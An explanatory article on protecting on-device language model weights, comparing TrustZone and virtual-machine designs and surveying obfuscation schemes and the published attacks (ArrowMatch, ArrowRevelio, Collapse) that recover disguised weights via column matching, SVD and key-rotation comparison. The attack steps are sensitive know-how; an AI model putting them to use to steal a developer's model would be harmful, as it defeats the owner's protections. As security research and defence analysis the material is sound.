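| Start the engine, read the model's description, build the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Clear an unbroken block of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash | about 4 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| Process the prompt on the CPU | 164 s |

Wang and colleagues report that all the preparation takes 11.6 seconds. Reading the weights takes up most of the rest of that time, and decryption takes the least.

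The largest speedup comes from the NPU, which processed prompts 12.5 times as fast as the CPU and would reduce the 164 seconds to about 13. The 11.6 seconds of preparation would then make up almost half the wait, so a practical design has to shorten preparation as well.

### TZ-LLM step by step

TZ-LLM runs a modified llama.cpp as a trusted application. The model stays encrypted in flash, and only the secure world's operating system can unlock its key. A request then proceeds as follows:

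1. The engine restores a saved copy of its starting state, which avoids most of the 2.3-second start-up.
2. The normal-world kernel clears memory directly after the existing secure region, and the storage system copies encrypted weights into it.
3. The secure world checks that the new memory adjoins the old, extends the protected region over it, and decrypts the weights there. It uses checksums to detect altered data.
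4. The CPU and NPU process each layer as soon as its weights are ready, while later layers go through steps 2 and 3.
5. After the answer, the secure world erases weights and returns memory as other apps need it, starting from the end of the region.

Wang and colleagues call this overlap pipelined restoration. It works because a language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the engine can prepare the next weights in advance. Suppose a model has four layers, and each takes one second to prepare and one second to compute. Doing these steps one at a time takes eight seconds. With overlap, the last layer is ready after four seconds, and its computation finishes at five.

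Overlapping loading with computation helps much less when the prompt is short. If each layer computes in 0.1 seconds, overlap reduces the total only from 4.4 seconds to 4.1, while a model already in memory would need 0.4. TZ-LLM therefore keeps some of the earliest layers in secure memory between requests if there is room. It releases memory from the end of the region, which preserves those layers and keeps the region contiguous.

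### Sharing the NPU

Giving the secure world its own complete NPU driver would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code on the test chip, and a flaw in any of them would be in the most trusted part of the phone. Handing the NPU from one complete driver to another also took 32 milliseconds.

TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to the normal-world driver and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world. For each secure task, the secure driver places an empty placeholder in the ordinary queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver blocks the normal world from operating the NPU, waits for any earlier task to finish, and then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it opened the memory sooner, a malicious task already running could copy the weights. The secure driver also numbers its tasks so that a compromised kernel can't repeat or reorder them.

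### What TZ-LLM costs in speed

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory and a Rockchip RK3588 processor. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-3.8B and Llama-3-8B, all at 8 bits, on prompts from three collections covering conversations, chat summaries and tasks that involve operating an app's screen. Phones run language models of this size, so the results apply to phones more directly than most measurements of model protection do.

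TZ-LLM cut the time to the first token by 76.1% to 90.9% compared with the simple TrustZone design, which is easy to beat because it uses only the CPU and starts from nothing each time. A more useful comparison is with an unprotected engine that also loads its weights from flash for each request. TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than that engine to produce the first token and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

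The overhead is higher when the comparison is with an unprotected phone that keeps the model in memory. Wang and colleagues report an overhead on the first token of 2.5 to 3.7 times for the conversation prompts, which are short, and 8.1% to 21.2% for the other two collections. At 512 tokens it was 13.0% to 18.9%, which suggests that Llama-3-8B would start answering after about 15 seconds instead of 13.

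A faster NPU would shorten those 13 seconds but not the loading time, so less of the loading would overlap with computation. TZ-LLM is also a poor fit for sparse models because it loads every expert, including those the request doesn't use, and keeps all the weights in memory while generating. That would cancel the memory saving that lets a phone run a model like Apple's 20-billion-weight AFM 3 Core Advanced.

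Other apps slow down slightly. A general benchmark scored up to 6.7% lower while the model was processing a prompt, mostly because the kernel was moving data to free up memory.

### FlexServe

FlexServe, designed by Wu and colleagues, runs the engine in TrustZone's secure world but protects the weights and KV cache page by page with a hypervisor's second set of page tables, so it doesn't have to clear an unbroken block of memory. On a NanoPC-T6 board with 8 GB of background memory use, obtaining 8 GB took 0.57 seconds this way and 6.44 seconds with an unbroken block.

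The ordinary operating system can still request memory back, although it can't read the contents. The engine selects which pages to release. It only has to erase the weights, because flash holds another copy, but it has to encrypt and save the KV cache before releasing those pages.

FlexServe uses the phone's existing NPU driver for secure tasks. While the NPU runs the model, the hypervisor hides the driver's code and data from the kernel and limits the NPU to protected pages. Switching between normal and secure use takes 0.21 milliseconds.

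Wang and colleagues had considered page tables for TZ-LLM and rejected them. In their tests, the extra address translation slowed ordinary programs by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, for as long as the protection was on. They also showed that four processor threads could clear an unbroken block of memory faster than the flash storage could fill it, so the pipeline could hide the time spent clearing. FlexServe limits the slowdown of ordinary programs by switching the page tables off when nobody has used the model for a while. It must first erase anything left in protected memory, so the next request starts without cached weights.

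The two teams share members at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. FlexServe's results favour the later design. With 8-bit models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights and nothing cached, FlexServe produced the first token 1.85 times as fast on average as a TrustZone design that had a pipeline and used the NPU but still needed contiguous blocks of memory. FlexServe's researchers built that comparison design themselves, and it resembles TZ-LLM but is not the published system. The advantage disappeared when the rest of the memory was empty, but phones rarely have that much free memory, so page-level protection probably suits them better. While generating text, FlexServe was 0.57% to 6.29% slower than unprotected inference.

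### ASGARD

Moon and colleagues' system, ASGARD, puts the whole model in a protected virtual machine with direct access to the NPU. It runs on an existing chip, the RK3588S, with the maker's NPU driver and secure monitor unchanged. ASGARD adds about 2,200 lines of code to the pKVM hypervisor, mainly to control which memory the NPU can reach. The hypervisor also resets the NPU whenever control of it changes, so that no data remains in it for the next user.

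The developer's server sends the model only after the virtual machine proves its identity through attestation. The virtual machine then encrypts the model for storage on the phone. The virtual machine won't start if the owner has unlocked the bootloader, the usual route to rooting an Android phone.

For MobileNetV1, a small image network, protection made a complete request take 2.01% longer. Networks that switch often between the NPU and CPU slowed down more, because each switch makes the processor leave the virtual machine and return. A small text-generating network ran 33.88% slower at first. Moon and colleagues then grouped the CPU steps together, which reduced the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%.

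That network used about 23 MB of memory, less than a three-hundredth of the size of Llama-3-8B, and the test covered a single generation step. ASGARD therefore shows that a protected virtual machine can use a phone-type NPU efficiently, but not that the virtual machine can load and release gigabytes of weights quickly. Wu and colleagues add that a virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and slows other programs even when the model is idle.

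| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | One growing TrustZone region for the weights, another for the KV cache | Scattered pages, used from the secure world | A protected virtual machine |
| NPU driver | Small secure driver plus the ordinary one | The ordinary driver, temporarily isolated | The ordinary driver, inside the virtual machine |
| Largest language model tested | 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights | A text network using about 23 MB |
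| Slowdown against unprotected inference | First token 5.2–28.3%, later tokens 1.3–4.9% | Later tokens 0.57–6.29% | From 1.36% faster to 6.07% slower |

Arm has designed a successor, the Confidential Compute Architecture, which encrypts protected memory and isolates it from the secure world. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports an overhead of 17% to 22% when models run this way. Wang and colleagues note that mobile devices don't yet have such hardware.

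### What full isolation leaves exposed

All three designs keep the weights from an intruder who controls the kernel, and FlexServe and TZ-LLM explicitly protect the KV cache too. The prompt is harder to protect. If the user types it into an ordinary app, a compromised kernel can read it before it enters protected memory and read the answer when it comes out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which disappears only if the app also runs in the secure world. Isolating only the model therefore does little for a user who mainly worries about an intruder reading their messages.

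The phone's owner can still prompt the model freely, and so train an imitation of it or search for prompts that defeat its safeguards.

Protected inference also reveals information indirectly. TZ-LLM exposes to the kernel how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU task takes, which can show the model's structure but not the values of its weights. The structure is seldom much of a secret if the developer started from a public model. Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through such side channels.

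An owner who opens the phone is a greater threat to a valuable model. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone with laboratory equipment could try to read the weights from the memory chips. All three designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

They also assume that the protected software has no exploitable flaws. Quarkslab has taken a key from the secure world of a Samsung phone, and a flaw in start-up code, like the MediaTek one first linked to Trustonic's TEE, could expose the keys to a stored model. TZ-LLM adds another risk because it runs llama.cpp inside the TEE, and researchers have found many memory errors in that engine. Encryption and checksums make it hard to substitute a malformed model file, but the prompt still comes from outside. If an attacker took over the engine, TZ-LLM would keep them out of other trusted applications, but they could read the weights.

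### What phones on sale do

Google announced AISeal on 7 October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for personal AI data, built from a protected virtual machine and pKVM. It should keep that data safe even if an attacker takes over Android completely.

The part that Google has begun to release stores personal information, such as messages and calendar entries. According to Elbalad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, Google also plans to support running models and agents inside the vault and direct access to the AI accelerator, but there is no date for either. Google has not said which phones have the storage feature. MediaTek has announced support for AISeal in its Dimensity 9600 Pro chip, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips are due to support it too, but a phone with a compatible chip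 doesn't necessarily run its assistant inside the vault.

The plan would address the problem with prompts better than the research designs do, because an assistant inside the vault could read the calendar there and pass only a permitted summary to Android. Google presents AISeal as protection for the user's data, not as a way to hide weights from the phone's owner.

Earlier documents could be misread as showing that phones already ran language models in protected memory. Droid Life's *Gemini Intelligence on Your Pixel or Galaxy Phone Looking Doubtful* (2026) lists pKVM among the requirements for Google's newest assistant features. This requires the phone to be able to run protected virtual machines, but it doesn't show that Gemini Nano runs in one. aospbooks, an unofficial guide to Android's source code, describes the system's on-device inference service as an isolated process, but process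 isolation wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the kernel.

Google's documents don't settle the question for models that Apple, Samsung and Huawei run with their own software. Samsung funded ASGARD, and a Huawei-backed fund supported TZ-LLM, whose prototype runs on an open-source system related to Huawei's phone system. Neither paper reports a commercial product. Phones leave the NPU in the normal world, so they would need new system software to run a design like TZ-LLM.

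Moving existing AI programs into Android's virtual machines also takes work, because code there has to follow a different programming model (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, *AnBridge*, 2026). In a post for Qualcomm's developer site, Heragu explains that the company replaced pKVM with its own hypervisor, Gunyah. ASGARD's changes to pKVM would therefore not carry over directly to phones that use Gunyah.

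## Splitting the model between protected memory and an untrusted accelerator

A phone can leave the accelerator in the normal world and give it disguised weights, instead of running the whole model in protected memory. The trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the key to the disguise and does the light calculations, while the accelerator does the heavy ones. This design is meant to protect the model from the device's owner, who can read everything outside the TEE. In August and September 2026, two research teams recovered close copies of small models from every earlier fast scheme they attacked, using the public models that the private ones were derived from.

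### What the accelerator gets to see

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying by the weight matrices takes about 66% of a language model's computation, and the products between tokens inside attention take another 25%. The remaining steps, such as normalisation and activation functions, take less than 8% and involve few of the weights, so split designs run these steps in the TEE.

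For each weight matrix W and input X, with one row of X per token, the work then proceeds as follows:

1. The TEE disguises the weights and releases the result, O(W), to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator computes X·O(W).
3. The TEE removes the effect of the disguise and obtains XW, the true output.

This saves time only if disguising the weights and correcting the output cost much less than computing XW inside the TEE.

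Adding a random number to every weight would hide the weights well. If R is the matrix of random numbers, then O(W) = W + R, and the accelerator returns XW + XR. The TEE has to subtract XR, but R is as large as W and has no pattern to exploit, so computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW, about 8.6 billion for a 512-token prompt and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. Using the accelerator therefore saves the TEE no multiplications. The TEE can't compute XR in advance either, because X depends on what the user types.

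ShadowNet, an earlier system for image networks, uses a dense mask but has the accelerator help with the correction. That exposes information about the mask, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out. (This team is not the one that built ModelObfuscator.)

### Four cheap transformations

Designers use disguises with a simple structure so that the correction takes little computation. Zhou and colleagues found the same four disguises in the schemes they studied. The times in the table come from their prototype and cover one layer of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The layer has 768 × 768 weights and processes 768 tokens.

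| Transformation | What the accelerator receives | How the TEE recovers XW | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S changes only a few weights | Subtracts XS, using only the changed weights | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B have only r columns each | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | 3.1 ms for r = 1, 9.5 ms for r = 4 |
| Column permutation | The columns of W in a secret order | Puts the output columns back in order | 4.1 ms |
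| Column scaling | Each column of W multiplied by its own secret number | Divides each output column by that number | 0.9 ms |

Like the dense mask, the low-rank mask can change every weight, but it takes less computation to apply because X is multiplied by A first and the result by Bᵀ. With r = 2, this takes about 8.4 million multiplications for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix above, roughly a thousandth as many as computing XR. But the mask is built from only two independent columns, which an attacker can exploit.

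A designer might hope to make up for the weakness of each transformation by stacking many of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that any affordable sequence of the four reduces to one formula:

O(W) = (W + S + L) × D × Π

In this formula, S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Scaling twice, for instance, is the same as scaling once by the product of the two scaling factors. An attack on this formula therefore covers every combination.

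### How direction reveals the order

A column of weights can be treated as a vector with a length and a direction. Permutation changes the order of the columns and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions either, since the developer wants to keep most of what the public model has learned. An attacker can therefore match the disguised columns to the public model's columns by direction.

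Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (−1, 2), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (−1.0, 2.1). The TEE swaps the private columns, then scales the new first column by 2 and the second by 0.5. The accelerator receives (−2.0, 4.2) and (1.55, 2.0), which look like neither the public nor the private weights.

The attacker measures how closely two columns a and b align with cosine similarity:

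cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. The value is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles.

| Released column | Similarity to public (3, 4) | Similarity to public (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (−2.0, 4.2) | 0.464 | 0.9998 |
| (1.55, 2.0) | 0.9999 | 0.433 |

The swap is now obvious. The attacker can undo the scaling by rescaling each released column to the length of its public counterpart, which gives (3.06, 3.95) and (−0.96, 2.02). These columns have exactly the same directions as the private ones, including any changes in direction from fine-tuning, and their lengths are within 4% of the private lengths. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated columns of that size tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the correct match is usually even easier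 to identify.

### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch. The attacker matches the columns by direction, sets their lengths from the public model, and then fine-tunes the copy on less than 1% of the original training set, using labels obtained by querying the protected model. They tested the attack on BERT, GPT-2 and the image model ViT, with five published protection schemes. The copies did 1.67 times as well as copies made from the public model and the same kind of queries without the disguised weights. Copies of an unprotected model did 1.70 times as well, so the disguises gave almost no protection.

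The same paper proposes a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. The TEE creates one secret column v by adding up multiples of the private columns. It then replaces each private column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ between columns, and shuffles the results. To correct the output, the TEE computes the single product Xv, subtracts the right multiple of it from each output column, and undoes the scaling and the shuffle. This is a low-rank mask with r = 1, combined with scaling and permutation.

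The ArrowMatch attack did only about 10% better against the ArrowCloak defence than against a model kept entirely inside the TEE. However, Wang and colleagues tested ArrowCloak with an attack that relies on the property ArrowCloak was designed to hide. On a machine with Intel SGX, a TEE for computer processors, a model protected by ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times as fast as one kept entirely inside the TEE.

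Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and base encryption on it. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, reject the argument. To prove that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer must show that anyone who can break the scheme could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues showed only that ArrowCloak's equations can be written in the form of LWE, which proves little because easy problems can be written that way too. The errors in LWE must also be random and independent of everything else, whereas ArrowCloak's errors are the differences between the public and private weights.

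### Removing the shared mask

A flawed proof doesn't show that a scheme can be broken, so Liu and colleagues also attacked ArrowCloak itself. Its weakness is that it adds a multiple of the same vector v to every column. For example, if each column in the earlier example had a third entry of 1 and v were (0, 0, 1), adding 7 times v to one column and subtracting 5 times v from the other would change the directions of both columns, but only through the third entry. An attacker could ignore that entry and match the original two-number columns as before.

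In a real model, v doesn't align with a single entry, so the attacker has to find it. The mask adds large multiples of v to all the columns, so the released columns vary most along v, and singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds it. The attack, ArrowRevelio, removes v from the public and the released weights, matches their columns one to one, and estimates how much of the mask each released column contains. It then subtracts the mask and divides by the estimated scale.

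ArrowRevelio needs only the public model and one copy of the disguised weights. It requires no queries or training data. Liu and colleagues found v to within 0.032 degrees and matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six tests with language, image-recognition and image-generation models. The recovered BERT, GPT-2 and ViT classifiers gave the same answer as the private models on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Recovering BERT took 11.5 seconds.

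Using more mask directions makes recovery less accurate but gives the TEE more work. The table shows results for BERT on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Mask directions (r) | Columns matched | Agreement with the private model | TEE's correction work, compared with doing the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
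| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The copy becomes useless only when the correction takes as much computation as running the multiplications in the TEE. At that point the low-rank mask has the same problem as the dense one. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations, so running times could differ.

### Collapse

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the general formula that covers all four transformations. Some schemes change their keys regularly so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. Collapse exploits this by recording several disguised versions of the same weights and comparing them.

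The attacker first works out which columns correspond between two versions by measuring the rank of groups of columns. A group's rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen from it so that none can be made by scaling and adding the others. Suppose each version has a mask of rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 columns together have rank 36, with 32 from the private columns and 2 from each mask. If the sets differ in one private column, the rank is 37. The attacker swaps columns until the rank drops to 36, then uses similar tests to match the columns one to one.

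With four aligned versions, the attacker can separate the masks from the weights, because only the masks change. Collapse then compares the result with the public model to restore the original column order, as ArrowMatch does. It substitutes public values for the entries that a sparse mask has probably changed, and fine-tunes the copy on at most 1% of the original amount of training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, ViT and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen2.5 model has 1.54 billion weights, about half as many as a typical phone language model. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

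| Scheme | Disguise tested | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.54% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.63% |
| TSQP | Column scaling | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | Column permutation | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | 90.33% |
| All four transformations | The general formula | 89.97% |
| No protection | None | 91.11% |
| Weights entirely hidden | Not applicable | 62.51% |

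The result for LoRO contrasts sharply with what its designers reported. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identified a statistical weakness in earlier schemes and proposed the low-rank mask to fix it. It reported a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94, against at least 3.37 for the alternatives, and an average inference time of 1.49 times the baseline, against 112 times for a model run entirely in the TEE. The figure of 112 is for a TEE without an accelerator. TZ-LLM and FlexServe avoid most of that slowdown by letting the TEE use the NPU, which weakens the case for splitting the model at all.

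Collapse is less conclusive about TSQP, a scheme for quantized models. TSQP keeps the quantization scale in the TEE and also trains the released weights to differ from the private ones, but Zhou and colleagues represented it as column scaling alone. For every scheme, they attacked only the weight transformation, not the complete system, and they ran each test in the table once.

All the language tests involved choosing between a few labels. A phone assistant writes long answers, and small errors in the recovered weights could build up from one token to the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors built up in a similar way in the image generator they recovered, which also works in repeated steps. It kept the main subject of each picture but changed accessories and background patterns. Neither team measured how well a recovered model writes. The size of a phone model is less of an obstacle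 to the attacks, because they treat each weight matrix separately, and Liu and colleagues' analysis predicts that the shared mask is easier to find in wider matrices.

Changing keys more often can therefore help the attacker by providing more versions to compare. Keeping the same keys does not stop ArrowRevelio, however, because it works from a single version.

### Mixing the columns together

Zhou and colleagues' attack depends on each column the TEE releases having a single counterpart in the public model. They propose an extended scheme that removes this property by making each released column a blend of two private columns.

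With the private columns from the earlier example, the TEE could release their sum, (2.1, 6.1), and the first plus twice the second, (1.1, 8.2). Both released columns are closer in direction to the public column (3, 4) than to (−1, 2), so matching by direction fails. The TEE can still recover the private columns with little computation. Twice the first released column minus the second is (3.1, 4.0), and the second minus the first is (−1.0, 2.1). In practice, the TEE performs the same subtractions on the accelerator's output.

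The scheme also mixes the rows of the weight matrix. The TEE applies the inverse mixing to the input before sending it, so the two changes cancel during the multiplication. The scheme can also add sparse and low-rank masks.

Against this scheme, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as an attacker gets without using the disguised weights. Results varied widely. The copy of the smaller Qwen model scored 66.94% at judging whether a review is positive, compared with 51.17% for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights.

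A scheme that saves arithmetic doesn't necessarily save much time. The extended scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one BERT block, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only 5 or 6 milliseconds of each, and nearly all the rest was spent moving data and correcting outputs in the TEE. A careful implementation would be faster than the prototype, which ran Python code that exchanged data through network-style connections. Moving data may also take less time on a phone, because its processors share the same memory.

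Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against the original form of Collapse and do not claim that it is secure in general. This limitation is important because ArrowCloak also did well against an attack that nobody had adapted to it. If the scheme mixed only columns, an adapted attack could look for the pair of public columns that combine to give each released column. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs, so an attacker could try them all. Mixing the rows as well should block this simple search, but nobody has shown that it blocks a better search.

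GroupCover (2024) already blended columns, but in larger groups and with more work for the TEE. It grouped columns by similarity, and Zhou and colleagues suspect an attacker could partly guess this similarity from the public model. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the field, schemes with security guarantees are slow because they exchange data with the TEE frequently, while the fast schemes are insecure. It proposes another scheme to resolve this trade-off.

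### Separating the private part before training

All the schemes above split a private model after it has been trained. By then, fine-tuning has usually changed every layer, so any part the designer sends to the accelerator contains private information. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) introduces TEESlice, in which the designer chooses the split before training.

The developer uses a public model as the backbone, leaves its weights unchanged, and attaches small layers called slices. Only the slices are trained on the private data. During training, the method repeatedly removes slices that contribute little, so the rest fit within a TEE's limited resources. On the device, the accelerator runs the backbone and the TEE runs the slices. An attacker who reads the accelerator's memory finds only weights that anyone can download, so ArrowMatch and Collapse have nothing private to recover. *TEESlice*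 (2024), a later account of the design, explicitly addresses attackers who have the public model.

Data still has to pass between the TEE and the accelerator, and the slices' output could reveal what they have learned. The TEE therefore masks that output with a one-time pad, adding fresh random numbers that it later removes. It also uses Freivalds' algorithm to check the accelerator's work. To verify that Y = XW, the TEE picks a random column vector s and compares Ys with X(Ws). For the 512-token example, this takes about 21 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass.

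The random numbers must be new each time. To remove them, the TEE needs their product with the weights, and calculating that during inference would take as much computation as the original multiplication. Some systems save time by preparing a fixed set of random patterns in advance and reusing them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies this reuse as a fundamental flaw. Its attacks defeat both a model's secrecy and the checks on the accelerator's results.

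TEESlice suits a developer whose contribution is a modest addition to a public model. Phones typically reserve at most a fifth of the secure memory needed for even a 160 MB addition, the size of one of Apple's adapters. The slices would have to be much smaller, or the phone would have to reserve more. The design also can't protect a secret base model, because the accelerator holds the backbone in plain form.

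### When there is no public model to compare

Both ArrowRevelio and Collapse assume that the attacker has the public model that the private one was derived from. This is realistic because most developers can't afford to train a language model from scratch. The attacker can identify the right public model by scoring candidates on how clearly their columns match the disguised ones. When Liu and colleagues did this, the correct GPT-2 model scored 0.805, while an independently trained GPT-2 model scored 0.009.

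When ArrowRevelio used the independent model, it matched only 0.09% of the columns. The resulting copy was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two answers, little better than guessing. This is the closest available evidence of how the attack would perform against a model that a company trained privately from scratch. It would probably fail, because two models can have the same structure and similar abilities without their columns pointing in the same directions.

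Collapse would still make progress without a related public model, because it uses one only in its final stage. The earlier stages remove the low-rank masks by comparing disguised versions with one another. For a scheme like LoRO, which doesn't shuffle or scale the columns, those stages alone should recover the private weights. For ArrowCloak, they would leave columns of unknown scale in an unknown order. An attacker would then need another way to connect the layers, perhaps using the data that passes between them if the TEE doesn't mask it. Zhou and colleagues did not test a model without a public parent.

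Many models fall between these cases. For example, the training that turns Gemma 4 into Gemini Nano 4 may be much heavier than the fine-tuning in these experiments, which took 6,315 steps for BERT. The further training moves the columns from their original directions, the harder they are to match. A privately trained model can also lose its advantage if one version leaks or the developer distributes it in a toolkit, because an attacker can then use that version as the reference for any later version trained from it.
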